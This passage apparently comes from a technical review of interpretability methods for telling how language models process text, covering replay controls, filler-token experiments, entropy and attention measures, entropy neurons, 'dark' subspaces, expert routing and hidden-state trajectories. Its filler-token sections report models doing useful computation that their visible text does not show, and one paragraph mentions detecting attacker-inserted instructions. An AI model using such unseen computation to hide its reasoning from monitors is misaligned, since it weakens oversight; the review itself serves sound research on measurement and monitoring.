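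To help separate these possibilities, the experimenter can replay the text under two prompts that contain the same words, one giving them as an instruction to follow a mode and the other presenting them as an unrelated quotation. The stored words are enough to explain a signal that is equally strong under both prompts, but not one that appears only when the model is supposed to follow the instruction. *Many Perturbations* uses a control of this kind for answers. One prompt presents a piece of text as an answer cue, and the other contains exactly the same text but labels it as unrelated.

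*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Both instructions name the word, but its representation was stronger when models were told to think about it. When they were told not to, the representation was still above the baseline.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) repeated the comparison in a model that handles images and text. While the model produced the sentence "This is a photo of a Y", its states aligned more closely with another concept X after "imagine a X" than after "do not think about a X". This held for 95 to 99% of concepts in layers 37 to 61. For an unrelated concept that neither instruction mentioned, the figure was 35 to 59%, with neither instruction consistently producing closer alignment.

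These experiments rule out the explanation that the word is merely present. However, they measure how strongly a model represents a concept, which is still content, and the model might also store the difference between "imagine" and "do not think" as content. Showing that the procedure has changed requires an intervention. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) copies the residual stream at the instruction's tokens from one run into another and counts how often the output flips. As a control, it does the same with content tokens that are matched for position and length and have the same wording in both runs. If the output flips only when the states at the instruction's tokens are copied, those states influence the output. To test a mode, one would instead copy the states at the text's tokens and check whether the model then behaves as the proposed procedure predicts.

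Replay also hides some effects. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) studied agents that operate a computer, and replaced each agent's past actions with the correct ones at every step. This made the hidden states comparable between clean and malicious inputs, but it also made it impossible to see how an agent's actions would have drifted. For the same reason, an experimenter who replays a fixed text can't observe where a mode would have led the model. What remains measurable is how probable each prompt makes the text. For a text *y* of *m* tokens and a prompt *P*, the average log-probability is

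ℓ_P(*y*) = (1/*m*) Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *P*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

and the difference between two prompts shows how much they change the model's predictions over identical text.

### Small models with a known pathway

In all the designs so far, the experimenter has to guess what happens inside the model. Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, avoided this by building small networks in which every answer must pass through two known intermediate states. The input is four numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* between 0 and 15, and the networks learn to compute

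*z*₂ = (*a* + *b* + *c*) mod 16

*z*₃ = (5*z*₂ + *d*) mod 16

*y* = *z*₃ mod 8

The part of the network that produces *z*₃ receives only *z*₂ and *d*, and the part that produces the answer *y* receives only *z*₃. Belay ran each input once normally and once after adding 8 to *z*₂ (modulo 16). Because 5 × 8 = 40 ≡ 8 (mod 16), this also shifts *z*₃ by 8, and the final step removes the difference. For the input (1, 1, 2, 1), *z*₂ = 4 and *z*₃ = 5 in the normal run, *z*₂ = 12 and *z*₃ = 13 in the altered run, and both runs answer 5.

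The input and the answer are the same in both runs, so you can't tell from either which path the network took. The experimenter knows the path because they set it, and can check that later steps respond to it. Five feed-forward networks and three small transformers passed these checks. This design gives firmer knowledge of the computation than any other. But the two runs apply the same formula to different intermediate values, so they differ more in internal state than in procedure.

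It is also uncertain whether such states arise without this construction. Belay trained three ordinary transformers on the answers alone, and all three answered perfectly. In one of them, linear probes at 20 combinations of layer and token position did not recover *z*₂ well enough to meet Belay's criteria. The best accuracy was 23.8% for the full value (guessing would score about 6%) and 45.5% for *z*₂ mod 8 (guessing would score about 12.5%).

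The arithmetic partly explains the first of these failures. The answer equals (5*z*₂ + *d*) mod 8, so it depends only on *z*₂ mod 8. A network trained only on answers can get them right without distinguishing 4 from 12, so the two paths that Belay built may not exist in it. The low score for *z*₂ mod 8 is harder to explain, although Belay notes that the information might be spread out or encoded nonlinearly.

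### When the visible text says nothing

Filler tokens are an extreme case of holding the text fixed. The experimenter inserts the same dots or numbers between every question and its answer, so the inserted text reveals nothing about a particular question. If the model does useful computation at those positions, it can be detected only in the model's internal states.

Early results were mostly discouraging. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens than when answering immediately. Small transformers could learn to use filler tokens, but only with training designed for this. Pfau and colleagues cautioned that larger models might behave differently.

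By 2025, some models answered more accurately when given filler tokens. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) report in *Reading Between the Dots* that Ryan Greenblatt found such gains in several commercial models. With 300 counting tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts rose from 18% to 34%. They then looked for the effect in open models, whose internal states they could inspect. On systems of equations, filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61% and that of Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. Gains were much smaller on sums of two remembered facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon.

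With the logit lens, Brauer and colleagues found the first atomic number at early filler positions, the second at later ones, and the total in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were still there but the total was missing, so the model had retrieved the numbers but failed to add them.

They also tested whether the answer depends on these states. For 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, they replaced the KV cache at the filler positions of one run with the cache from the other. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens and became the output in 13% of pairs. In sums of two facts, replacing the cache at only the 12 positions where the first fact was readable produced 93% of the effect of replacing it at all the filler positions.

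This is good evidence that a transformer can do useful computation that the text doesn't reflect. But the states that Brauer and colleagues decoded held numbers and names, which are content, like the carries in Yan's sums. One of their comparisons is more about procedure. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its reasoning for a system of equations, each intermediate value appeared in the hidden states just before the model wrote it down. With filler, the values appeared in the same layer order as when the model answered immediately, but across more positions. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a visual impression from one task and do not claim that the two algorithms differ.

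In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models and found large differences in how much counting from 1 to 100 improved their accuracy. Counting raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. GLM-5 did not improve significantly on either task, and DeepSeek V3.2 improved only on multiplication.

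The type of filler also mattered. In Qwen3-235B, the types that hurt performance the most when the prompt contained no solved examples helped the most when it contained five or ten. In another Qwen model, lists of animals or colours reduced multiplication accuracy from about 90% to almost zero because the model stopped using the short answer format.

Baherwani and colleagues also blocked the filler tokens in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them. The filler still improved accuracy on multiplication without solved examples, even though its positions had no access to the question and so could not have been processing it. Extra tokens also change the positions of later tokens and the distribution of attention, and either change might help. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of hidden reasoning unless a test such as the cache transplant supports it.

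### Varying one thing at a time

Filler experiments try to add computation without adding meaningful text, whereas a request to reason step by step adds both. The position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues that much research on reasoning confuses three things: the meaning of the visible reasoning (*S*), the path of the task-relevant hidden states (*Z*), and the amount of serial computation (*B*). When a prompt changes all three at once, an improvement in performance doesn't show which one caused it.

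Wang asks for designs that vary these factors separately, pair every manipulation with a matched control, and state in advance which result would count for which explanation. A minimal version has six conditions:

- a baseline
- a change to the content of the visible reasoning
- a control text that uses as much computation but lacks that content
- an intervention on the hidden states
- a sham intervention of similar cost
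- extra computation alone

If extra computation recovers most of the gain, the content of the reasoning probably mattered little. Wang treats results from probes alone as at most suggestive.

In Wang's own experiments, hidden-state methods did best on school mathematics, visible reasoning on questions that required an explicit search plan, and extra computation on harder mathematics. The margins were 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points, and Wang had assigned the tasks to these categories beforehand. Wang's separation of the factors is more useful for this report than the rankings.

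The separation can't be complete, however, because changing the text *S* always changes the hidden states *Z*, even though an experimenter can edit the states and leave the existing text alone. The control text is therefore essential, since it also changes the states and differs from the main condition mostly in what it says.

### What counts as the right answer

Even in a well-controlled experiment on modes, researchers need to know which procedure the model used in each run. When the mode is set by instruction, the label records only the instruction in the prompt. The model may ignore that instruction, change only the style of its output, or use the same computation for two different instructions.

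Labeling runs by the instruction given can make a better detector of the procedure look worse. Suppose a model always reasons step by step when told to, but reasons by analogy in only 60% of the runs where it is asked to, and reasons step by step in the rest. If the two instructions are equally common, a perfect detector of the procedure agrees with the labels in 80% of runs. A probe that only detects the stored instruction agrees in all of them, so choosing the probe with the higher accuracy would select the wrong one.

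The LessWrong post partly concedes this point. It calls the modes scaffolding and suggests that they mark points in a continuous space, so that the internal readings contain the mode along with much else. That may be right, but it leaves unclear what the accuracy figures measure, because the experiment has no separate measurement of the processing to compare them with.

Better labels have to come from something other than the instruction. Belay set the internal state directly, and researchers comparing sorting models removed an attention layer to find out which models relied on it. Labels can also come from tasks where a statement in the prompt contradicts a fact the model remembers, since the answer indicates which source the model used. An open-ended explanation of why the sky is blue has no answer that would indicate the process behind it in this way, and nobody has identified the components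 whose removal would distinguish an explanation by analogy from a step-by-step one.

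## Choosing what to read from a single step

An experimenter with runs to compare must decide which numbers to read from them. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers and a residual stream of 3,072 dimensions, so its hidden states alone provide 86,016 numbers per token, and these hold a lot of information about what the text says. Researchers therefore often compute a few summaries whose formulas don't refer to particular words, such as how uncertain a prediction is or how widely a head spreads its attention. Such a summary can still depend on the words, because they affect its inputs.

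### Uncertainty about the next token

The simplest measures come from the logits. If *p*ᵥ is the probability of token *v* after softmax, the top-token probability is the largest *p*ᵥ, and the entropy is

H(*p*) = −Σᵥ *p*ᵥ log₂ *p*ᵥ

Suppose a model gives four candidate next tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The top-token probability is 0.5, and the entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. If the model instead gave two candidates 1/2 each, the top-token probability would still be 0.5, but the entropy would be 1 bit.

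These measures could reveal something about processing if, for example, recall produced one strong candidate and calculation produced several close ones. They also stay the same if the four tokens swap probabilities. But the text largely determines how predictable the next word is. Entropy is low in the middle of a stock phrase and higher at the start of a new sentence, however the model works. Synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch" can split the probability and raise the entropy even when the meaning is clear.

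Entropy also depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the logits in the example give an entropy of 1.19 bits instead of 1.75. An experimenter who computes entropy from the probabilities used for sampling may therefore detect the temperature setting rather than a difference in how the model processes the text.

*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) defines 13 measures for a single token. They include entropy, surprisal (−log *p*(*x*), which is high when the token *x* that appeared was improbable), and the divergence between one prediction and the next.

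### Where attention goes

The same entropy formula applies to a row of attention weights, where it distinguishes a head that focuses on one token from a head that pools many. The *lookback ratio* is the share of attention on the supplied context, such as a document in the prompt, as opposed to the text the model has written. Torrielli and colleagues average the weights over heads and add them up over layers, but one invented row is enough to show the calculation:

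| Token | Start marker | Context word 1 | Context word 2 | Generated word | Current token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The entropy is 1.875 bits, and the lookback ratio is 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375. The rationale for this ratio is that a model can take an answer from a document only through attention, but can recall a fact from its weights.

Half of the attention in this row goes to the start marker, which carries no information about the text. Such a token is called an *attention sink*. Cancedda (2024) explains in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* that a head's weights must add up to one even when no token has useful information for the head, so trained models put the excess weight on the first token. The sink share, usually the total weight on the first token or the first four tokens, can therefore indicate how inactive a head is.

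The sink also distorts the other two measures. If its share rises to 0.9 and the remaining tokens keep their proportions, the entropy falls to 0.64 bits and the lookback ratio to 0.075, although the head still divides the rest of its attention in the same way. The lookback ratio also depends on how the start marker is treated. Counting it as context would raise the original ratio from 0.375 to 0.875, and leaving it out of the calculation would give 0.75.

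Another problem is that attention entropy can grow with the length of the text. A head that attends equally to *n* tokens has an entropy of log₂ *n*, which is about 6.6 bits for 100 tokens and 10 bits for 1,000. A large attention weight also doesn't necessarily mean that much information is moved, because a token with a very small value vector contributes little however much attention it receives.

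### What the KV cache adds

Because earlier entries in the KV cache stay fixed, a measure of how the cache changes at one step must describe either the new entry or its effect on some summary of the whole. For instance, if *k̄*ₜ is the average of a head's first *t* keys, then

*k̄*ₜ − *k̄*ₜ₋₁ = (*k*ₜ − *k̄*ₜ₋₁) / *t*

A large change could mean that the model has begun to store something unlike what came before, or only that the text is still short. Because of the division by *t*, a new key at the same distance from the average shifts it four times as much at token 100 as at token 400. A classifier that uses this measure may therefore be detecting length.

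Many models, including the Llama family, also rotate each key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the same word has different keys in different places unless the experimenter undoes the rotation. Values are not rotated, but they hold the information that attention heads copy between tokens, which is largely content.

### The size of the hidden state

A hidden state's norm is its length, ‖*h*‖ = √(Σₖ *h*ₖ²). Every layer adds to the residual stream, but the norm often mostly reflects a few enormous coordinates rather than how much work the layers have done. Torrielli and colleagues, following Sun and colleagues, note that these coordinates are in a small set of channels that barely depends on the input, and that they dominate at the opening token and at delimiters.

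If 999 of a state's 1,000 coordinates have size 1 and the last has size 100, the last accounts for 91% of the squared norm. Two otherwise unrelated states that share this coordinate have a cosine similarity of about 0.91, so two very different texts can look almost the same. Torrielli and colleagues measure this dominance as Σₖ∈ₛ *h*ₖ² / ‖*h*‖², where *S* contains every channel whose median size is more than ten times the median over all channels.

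They used models that translate hidden states into short written explanations, and tested how well their 13 measures could pick out tokens whose explanations would mention a threat, such as an instruction that an attacker has inserted in a document. In 11 of 14 combinations of model and dataset, the best single measure came from the hidden states. In 12 of the 14, however, a simple classifier that saw only each token's position and role in the chat did better than the best single measure. Whether a high or a low value of a measure pointed to a threat also varied between datasets and models. Finding threats is a different task from identifying procedures, but these results are a good reason to compare any single-step measure with position and role in the chat first.

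### Neurons that regulate confidence

A normalisation step rescales the final hidden state before the output matrix (the unembedding) turns it into logits, so doubling the whole state leaves the logits unchanged. Enlarging only part of the state does change them, which gives the model a way to alter its confidence without favouring any word.

Let the final state be *r* + *n*, where *n* is at right angles to *r* and lies in directions that the output matrix *W* barely reads, so that *Wn* ≈ 0. If the normalisation divides by the root mean square of the *d* coordinates, as in Llama models, the logits are

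*z* ≈ √*d* · *Wr* / √(‖*r*‖² + ‖*n*‖²)

The vector *n* no longer appears in the numerator, but a larger *n* shrinks every logit by the same factor. If *n* is √3 times as long as *r*, every logit is half what it would be without *n*, which has the same effect as a temperature of 2. In the example with four candidates, the top probability falls from 0.5 to 0.37 and the entropy rises from 1.75 to 1.94 bits, while the ranking stays the same.

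*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) showed that trained models use this mechanism. Each neuron, a unit of a feed-forward layer, adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Earlier researchers had found neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 models with large output vectors but little direct effect on the logits, and had named them *entropy neurons*. Stolfo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to rank the directions of the residual stream by how strongly the output matrix amplifies them. In GPT-2 Small, roughly the last dozen of the 768 directions had singular values close to zero, and the entropy neurons wrote almost exclusively to those.

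They then fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured how much the model's loss changed, first letting the normalisation scale adjust and then freezing it. Freezing the scale did not significantly change the effect for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. Neurons in LLaMA2 7B showed the same pattern, changing the entropy of the prediction while rarely changing the top token.

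Stolfo and colleagues also fed GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each repeated once. Models predict a repeat with high confidence, and one entropy neuron seemed to counteract this. When the researchers capped its activation during the repeat at its average from the first reading, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. Disabling attention heads that detect repetition reduced the neuron's activity. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right but prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong.

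This neuron is a strong candidate for a signal that is not about particular words. It responded to repetition across 100 different passages, the experiments identified both its causes and its effects, and it changes the prediction without favouring a token. But a reader can also see the repetition in the text. The same study also found *token frequency neurons*, which favour some words over others by moving the prediction towards or away from overall word frequencies.

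Later work has confirmed the mechanism but found it less important. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the variable scale in GPT-2 models with a fixed number, one normalisation step at a time, and briefly retrained the models after each replacement. Entropy neurons should have no effect in such models, and Baroni and colleagues confirmed that they were inactive. Yet the loss on a filtered test set rose by only about 0.03 to 0.1, so GPT-2 can predict text nearly as well without them. The largest model failed badly on a tiny share of unfiltered texts, apparently because it was extremely overconfident. Losing a hedging mechanism could explain this, but removing the normalisation also changes much else.

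Base models and their post-trained versions differ in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in both and concluded that these neurons can't explain the difference. The comparison relied on the neurons' weights, so their activity might still differ. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes entropy neurons as adjusting predictions at the output stage, and distinguishes this from how a model computes confidence while answering.

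*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) comes closer to a difference in procedure. It studied models whose context contradicted what they had learned in training. Fixing the entropy neurons at their average activation made the models switch between these two sources more often than doing the same to 100 random sets of neurons. Entropy neurons may therefore influence which source the model uses for an answer, as well as how confident it is in that answer.

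### The weakly read subspace

Entropy neurons write to a very narrow set of directions. A few months before Stolfo and colleagues, Cancedda examined a wider set in LLaMa2 models, the 5% of directions that the output matrix amplifies least. He called these directions *dark* because they barely show up in the logit lens. He suspected that a model might use them to track global features of a text without disturbing the next prediction. If so, they would be an obvious place to look for a signal about processing.

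His experiments pointed to attention sinks instead. In the 13B model, a feed-forward layer near the start writes a very large and almost entirely dark vector into the first token's residual stream. This vector attracts surplus attention from other tokens and stays until the last few layers remove it. Deleting the dark component from all tokens, or from the first token alone, sharply increased the loss. Swapping dark components between different texts at every position except the first caused no comparable increase. Cancedda concluded that the dark subspace mainly serves to support the sink.

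In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) found another function of dark components at positions after the first token, which they left unchanged. They gave models 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again, and swapped dark components between sequences in four consecutive layers at a time. In Qwen3-8B, swaps in a wide range of early and middle layers reduced copying accuracy almost to zero. As a control, they swapped moderately read directions, chosen to harm ordinary text prediction as much as the dark swaps did, and copying remained largely intact. The effect was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B.

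Both studies can be right. Cancedda measured the average loss on ordinary text, and Kuleshova and colleagues also found that this loss changed little across most layers. Kuleshova and colleagues then compared questions where a passage contradicts a known fact with questions that have no passage. On one dataset with contradicting passages, scrambling the dark components in layers 20 to 23 of Qwen3-8B reduced its preference for the passage's answer from 88% to 22%, while the control reduced it to 81%. When questions about cities came with no passage, scrambling reduced accuracy from 100% to 99%, while the control reduced it to 83%.

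Kuleshova and colleagues propose a simple measure of reliance on context, the *dark matter ratio*:

DMR = ‖*P*ₕ*h*‖ / ‖*h*‖, where *P*ₕ*h* is the dark component of *h*

If a hidden state pointed in a random direction, this ratio would be about √0.05, or 0.22. Scaling up the dark component made the models follow the passage more often, and scaling it down made them follow it less often. In Llama-3.1-8B, though, the benefit of scaling up peaked at a modest strength.

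However, a model that relies little on its context is not necessarily recalling an answer. As scrambling made the passage's answer less likely, the remembered answer and an unrelated wrong answer became more likely by almost the same amount. The models seem to have shifted toward whatever was generally plausible. The ratio may therefore measure how much a model uses its context, but not what it does instead.

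The dark directions also affect which words the model predicts. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) tested the 5% of directions in the final hidden state that the unembedding amplifies least, in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. Replacing a text's component in these directions with the average over many texts moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much.

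This happens because most tokens have almost no chance of being next. Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of 1/2, and a change raises one logit by ε and lowers the other by ε. The logits move a squared distance of 2ε². The change in the prediction is approximately half the probability-weighted variance of the logit changes, which is ε²/2. The same change to two very improbable tokens moves the logits equally far but leaves the prediction almost unchanged. Xu found that the dark directions carry a large share of the difference between the leading candidates, so a weakly amplified signal can determine which word comes next.

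This finding may not apply to entropy neurons, because Stolfo and colleagues used only the last 12 of 768 directions in GPT-2 Small and about the last 1% in LLaMA2 7B. In the middle layers, "dark" means only that the output matrix reads a direction weakly. Later layers can still read that direction strongly and convert its information into words.

### How much of the network a prediction needs

All the measures so far depend on choosing a particular place to look. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse or Dense?*, instead estimate how much of the whole network a prediction requires. They treat the model as a graph in which each edge carries a vector, such as what one head moves from one token to another. Their method works in four steps:

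1. Score each edge by the sum of the absolute values in its vector.
2. Start at the final hidden state and work backwards, keeping only connected edges above a threshold. The edges that remain form a *trace*.
3. Set the other edges to zero, run the model, and measure the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the new and the original token probabilities.
4. Repeat this at 15 thresholds and plot the error against the share of edges in the trace.

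The *computation density* is the area under that curve:

ρ = ∫₀¹ ε(*s*) d*s*

where ε(*s*) is the error when the trace contains a share *s* of all edges. If the error falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, the density is 0.5. If a quarter of the edges reduces the error to 0.1 and half of them to 0, the density is only about 0.15.

Kervadec and colleagues applied this to 5,000 short fragments of encyclopedia text and 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. On average, the error fell roughly in a straight line, so accurate predictions needed much of the network. In OLMo2-7B, traces with about 30% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely token but not the full distribution. Density also varied considerably between inputs, and one unfinished passage about the history of mathematics in economics scored 0.8.

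They describe this variation as shifts between sparse and dense regimes. But the distribution of densities is roughly bell-shaped, which suggests a continuum rather than two distinct ways of processing.

Density comes closer than entropy to measuring processing, and the two are only weakly correlated (0.06 to 0.28). But the same inputs tended to produce dense computation in different models, with an average rank correlation of 0.48 between pairs of models. Rarer words required denser computation in every model tested for this, and density fell with position in three of five. A reader of the text could see both word frequency and position, so an experimenter would have to account for them before attributing a difference in density to a mode. The density estimate also depends on how the method selects edges. A large vector may have little effect, and setting edges to zero can push the model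 into states that never occur in normal use.

### Expert routing and text about the model

Some models choose which parts of the network to use. In a mixture-of-experts model, as ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) explain in *Mixture-of-Experts*, a learned router selects a few specialised subnetworks, called experts, for each token and leaves the rest idle. The router gives every expert a score, and softmax converts these scores into probabilities *q*ₑ. With *n* experts, the normalised routing entropy is

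*R* = −Σₑ *q*ₑ log₂ *q*ₑ / log₂ *n*

which is 0 when all the probability is on one expert and 1 when it is equally spread. Routing is an appealing measure because it records a real choice between parts of the network, but the router makes that choice from a hidden state full of content. The entropy also omits which experts the router prefers, so two tokens can have the same *R* and use entirely different experts.

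In a 2026 LessWrong post, Shorthill, an independent developer, reported that routing changes when a text is about the model processing it. Each prompt began and ended with the same paragraph about routing in transformers. The middle paragraph had two versions that differed in one word, "this system" or "a system", and had the same number of tokens. Shorthill ran 30 such pairs through five models from four organisations and compared the two versions' routing entropy at the last token and averaged over all tokens.

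Every model showed a difference with *p* below 0.05 on at least one of the two measures, but not always on the same one. With ten possible tests, the Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons would require *p* below 0.005. Qwen 397B, GLM-5 and DeepSeek R1 meet that threshold, but DeepSeek V3.1 (*p* = 0.011) and gpt-oss-120b (*p* = 0.021) do not.

Two controls tested the effect of word choice. In DeepSeek V3.1, changing "a paradox" to "this paradox" in texts about subjects such as Escher's staircases had no clear effect: 14 of 30 pairs differed in the expected direction. In GLM-5, "this system" and "your system" differed from "a system" in much the same way, and did not differ significantly from each other.

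Shorthill also withdrew his earlier results. In ten experiments, routing entropy had seemed to rise with prompt complexity, with a correlation of 0.84 in DeepSeek R1. He then found that entropy correlated more strongly with the number of tokens, at 0.88. When he measured entropy at only the last token, its correlation with complexity was 0.02. The later comparison avoids this mistake by using equal token counts. But he tested all five models on the same 30 pairs, and nobody appears to have published an independent replication or a correction. LessWrong's moderators rejected the post under their rules on AI-assisted writing and quality, so it has had little expert scrutiny.

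Even if the effect is real, self-reference is part of the text's content, because "this system" and "a system" refer to different things and anyone can tell the versions apart from the prompt. The reading at the last token is more interesting because that token belongs to a closing paragraph that is identical in both versions. As in fixed-text replay, a difference there shows that something about the earlier text has carried over into the processing of the same words. What carried over could simply be a record of which system the middle paragraph was about.

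The contrast could at most show that text about the model affects routing differently from equally specific text about something else, and the controls only partly establish that. "This" and "your" both point to a particular system, but "a" does not. Shorthill also ran the paradox control on one model and the "your" comparison mainly on another. A better test would compare "this system" with an equally definite reference to a different machine, using the same sentences in all five models. Linking the routing to a procedure would require a different experiment, which keeps what the text refers to fixed and changes only how the model has to work out its answer.

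## Reading the path of hidden states through a text

The measures so far describe a model at a single token or average over separate tokens. The way a model works through a problem may instead show in how its hidden states change from one token or sentence to the next. Researchers call the sequence of these states a trajectory, and several recent studies treat it as a path through the model's vector space and measure its shape.

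### Position, velocity, curvature and directness

Let *y*₁, …, *y*_T be a sequence of states from one layer, in text order. Each can be the hidden state of one token or the average of the hidden states in a sentence. The *position* at step *t* is *y*ₜ, and the *velocity* is the difference between successive states, *v*ₜ = *y*ₜ₊₁ − *y*ₜ.

The *Menger curvature* of three successive states is 1/*R*, where *R* is the radius of the circle that passes through them. If θ is the angle between the two velocities, it equals

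κₜ = 2 sin θ / ‖*y*ₜ₊₁ − *y*ₜ₋₁‖

and is zero when the states lie on a straight line. *Directness* describes the whole path. It divides the distance between the first and last states by the distance travelled:

*D* = ‖*y*_T − *y*₁‖ / Σₜ ‖*v*ₜ‖

Suppose a path goes from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (3, 4). It turns by a right angle, travels 7 units and ends 5 units from its start, so its directness is 5/7, or about 0.71. Its curvature is 2 × 1/5 = 0.4, the curvature of a circle of radius 2.5.

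Velocity, curvature and directness depend only on differences between states, which makes them attractive for separating processing from content. If *y*ₜ = *c* + *r*ₜ, where *c* is a constant part that reflects the text's topic and language, subtracting one state from another removes *c*. The changes in *r*ₜ remain, and they can still reflect content because what a text says also changes from sentence to sentence.

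### Texts that share a logical skeleton

*The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the path follows an argument's logic rather than its subject matter. The researchers had GPT-5 write 30 logical skeletons, each a list of 8 to 16 formulas in which later lines follow from earlier ones. One skeleton starts with *A* → *B* and *B* → *C*, and a later line adds *A*, so *B* and then *C* follow.

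GPT-5 then rewrote every skeleton as sentences about each of 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. In the weather version of this skeleton, the first line became "If moisture converges over the city, then thunderclouds develop." In the finance version, it became a rule about when a firm can meet its interest payments. There are 2,400 combinations of skeleton, topic and language, but the dataset contains 2,430 sequences, and the paper does not explain the difference.

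Zhou and colleagues fed the texts to six Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They took the hidden states after the final layer and averaged them over the tokens of each step, a procedure known as mean pooling. To compare two texts, they used cosine similarity for position and velocity, and the correlation between the two series of values for curvature. The table gives the averages for Qwen3 0.6B, first with the steps in order and then after random shuffling:

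| Measure | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Position, steps shuffled | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Velocity, steps shuffled | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Curvature, steps shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Position mostly reflects language. About a quarter of the text pairs with the same logic or topic also share a language. If the averages of 0.26 and 0.30 cover all pairs, the pairs that share a language would alone contribute about 0.2 to each. For velocity and curvature, texts with the same logic are the most similar, even though they differ in topic and language. The ranking was the same in the other five models, where curvature similarity was between 0.46 and 0.58 for texts with the same logic and never above 0.17 for texts with the same topic or language.

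Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models have internalised logic beyond surface form. They see this as a challenge to the "stochastic parrot" view that language models recombine text without understanding it.

The paper also proposes a theory in which reasoning is a smooth flow and logic controls its velocity. But a smooth curve can pass through any finite sequence of distinct points, and Zhou and colleagues accept that nobody can rigorously verify smoothness when text comes in discrete pieces. Their proposition linking logic to velocity applies the fundamental theorem of calculus: the change between two states is the integral of the velocity between them. This is true of any smooth path, even one through a text that contains no reasoning. The evidence for their conclusion therefore comes from the similarity figures.

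### What a shared template could explain

Texts built from the same skeleton share much more than their logic. The instructions to GPT-5 required the same number of steps in the same order, each starting with a number in brackets. If the third step is a general rule and the fourth a short statement of fact in one text, they are in every other topic and language too. In the published examples, later steps also cite earlier ones by number. Most versions of the sixth step contain "[1]" and "[5]" in both English and German.

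These regularities could shape the path even in a model that had learned no logic. A step from a conditional to a plain fact drops words such as "if" and "then". Dropping them could shift the average state in a similar direction whatever the topic, which would make the velocities similar too.

Curvature can depend on step length alone. Suppose the hidden states of all tokens are independent random draws around one fixed point, with total variance σ². The average over a step of *n* tokens then has variance σ²/*n*. In a high-dimensional space, the averages of three successive steps of *n* tokens form a roughly equilateral triangle with sides of σ√(2/*n*), and the curvature is about √(3*n*/2)/σ. Doubling the step length from 10 to 20 tokens would raise the curvature by 41%. Two texts with the same pattern of long and short steps would therefore have correlated curvatures, even though this example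 involves no reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues take the shuffling result as evidence that the order of the reasoning matters. But if each text gets its own random order, shuffling also destroys the alignment between templates. The third step may be a rule in one text and a fact in another, so the similarity should collapse whether it came from the logical order or from the template. Applying the same shuffle to all versions of a skeleton would be more informative. The third steps would still match in wording and length, but the argument would no longer be in logical order. Any similarity that survived would probably come from the template.

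Two further controls could help decide between the explanations. A text-only control would build the paths from features that require no language model, such as each step's length, connectives and references to other steps. If those paths were as similar within a skeleton as the paths of hidden states, the similarity would be no reason to credit the model with logic. The other control would use a transformer with random weights, which receives the same tokens in the same positions but has learned neither logic nor that the German "wenn" means "if". It would therefore mainly test the effects of length, layout and numbering. Zhou and colleagues report neither control.

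One could also keep the template and change the logic. "If *A* then *B*" and "*A*" together imply *B*, but "if *A* then *B*" and "*B*" do not imply *A*. Swapping the second premise and the conclusion therefore turns the valid argument into the invalid one, while keeping the same words and total length. A path that distinguished valid from invalid arguments on new topics would be much better evidence that the model represents logic.

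Even this would concern something the text says. The models in the experiment read finished arguments and did not have to derive anything. Zhou and colleagues limit their claims to understanding and do not study generation, so they do not relate the shape of the path to whether a model answers correctly. Their result could show that a model represents the form of an argument, but not that it reached a conclusion by one procedure rather than another.

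### Why longer texts have less direct paths

When a model writes its own text, the length varies, and path measures can change with length even if nothing else does. Consider a random walk of *T* independent steps, each with an average of zero and a typical length of *s*. Steps in different directions partly cancel, so the walk typically ends about *s*√*T* from its start, while the distance travelled is about *sT*. Its directness is therefore

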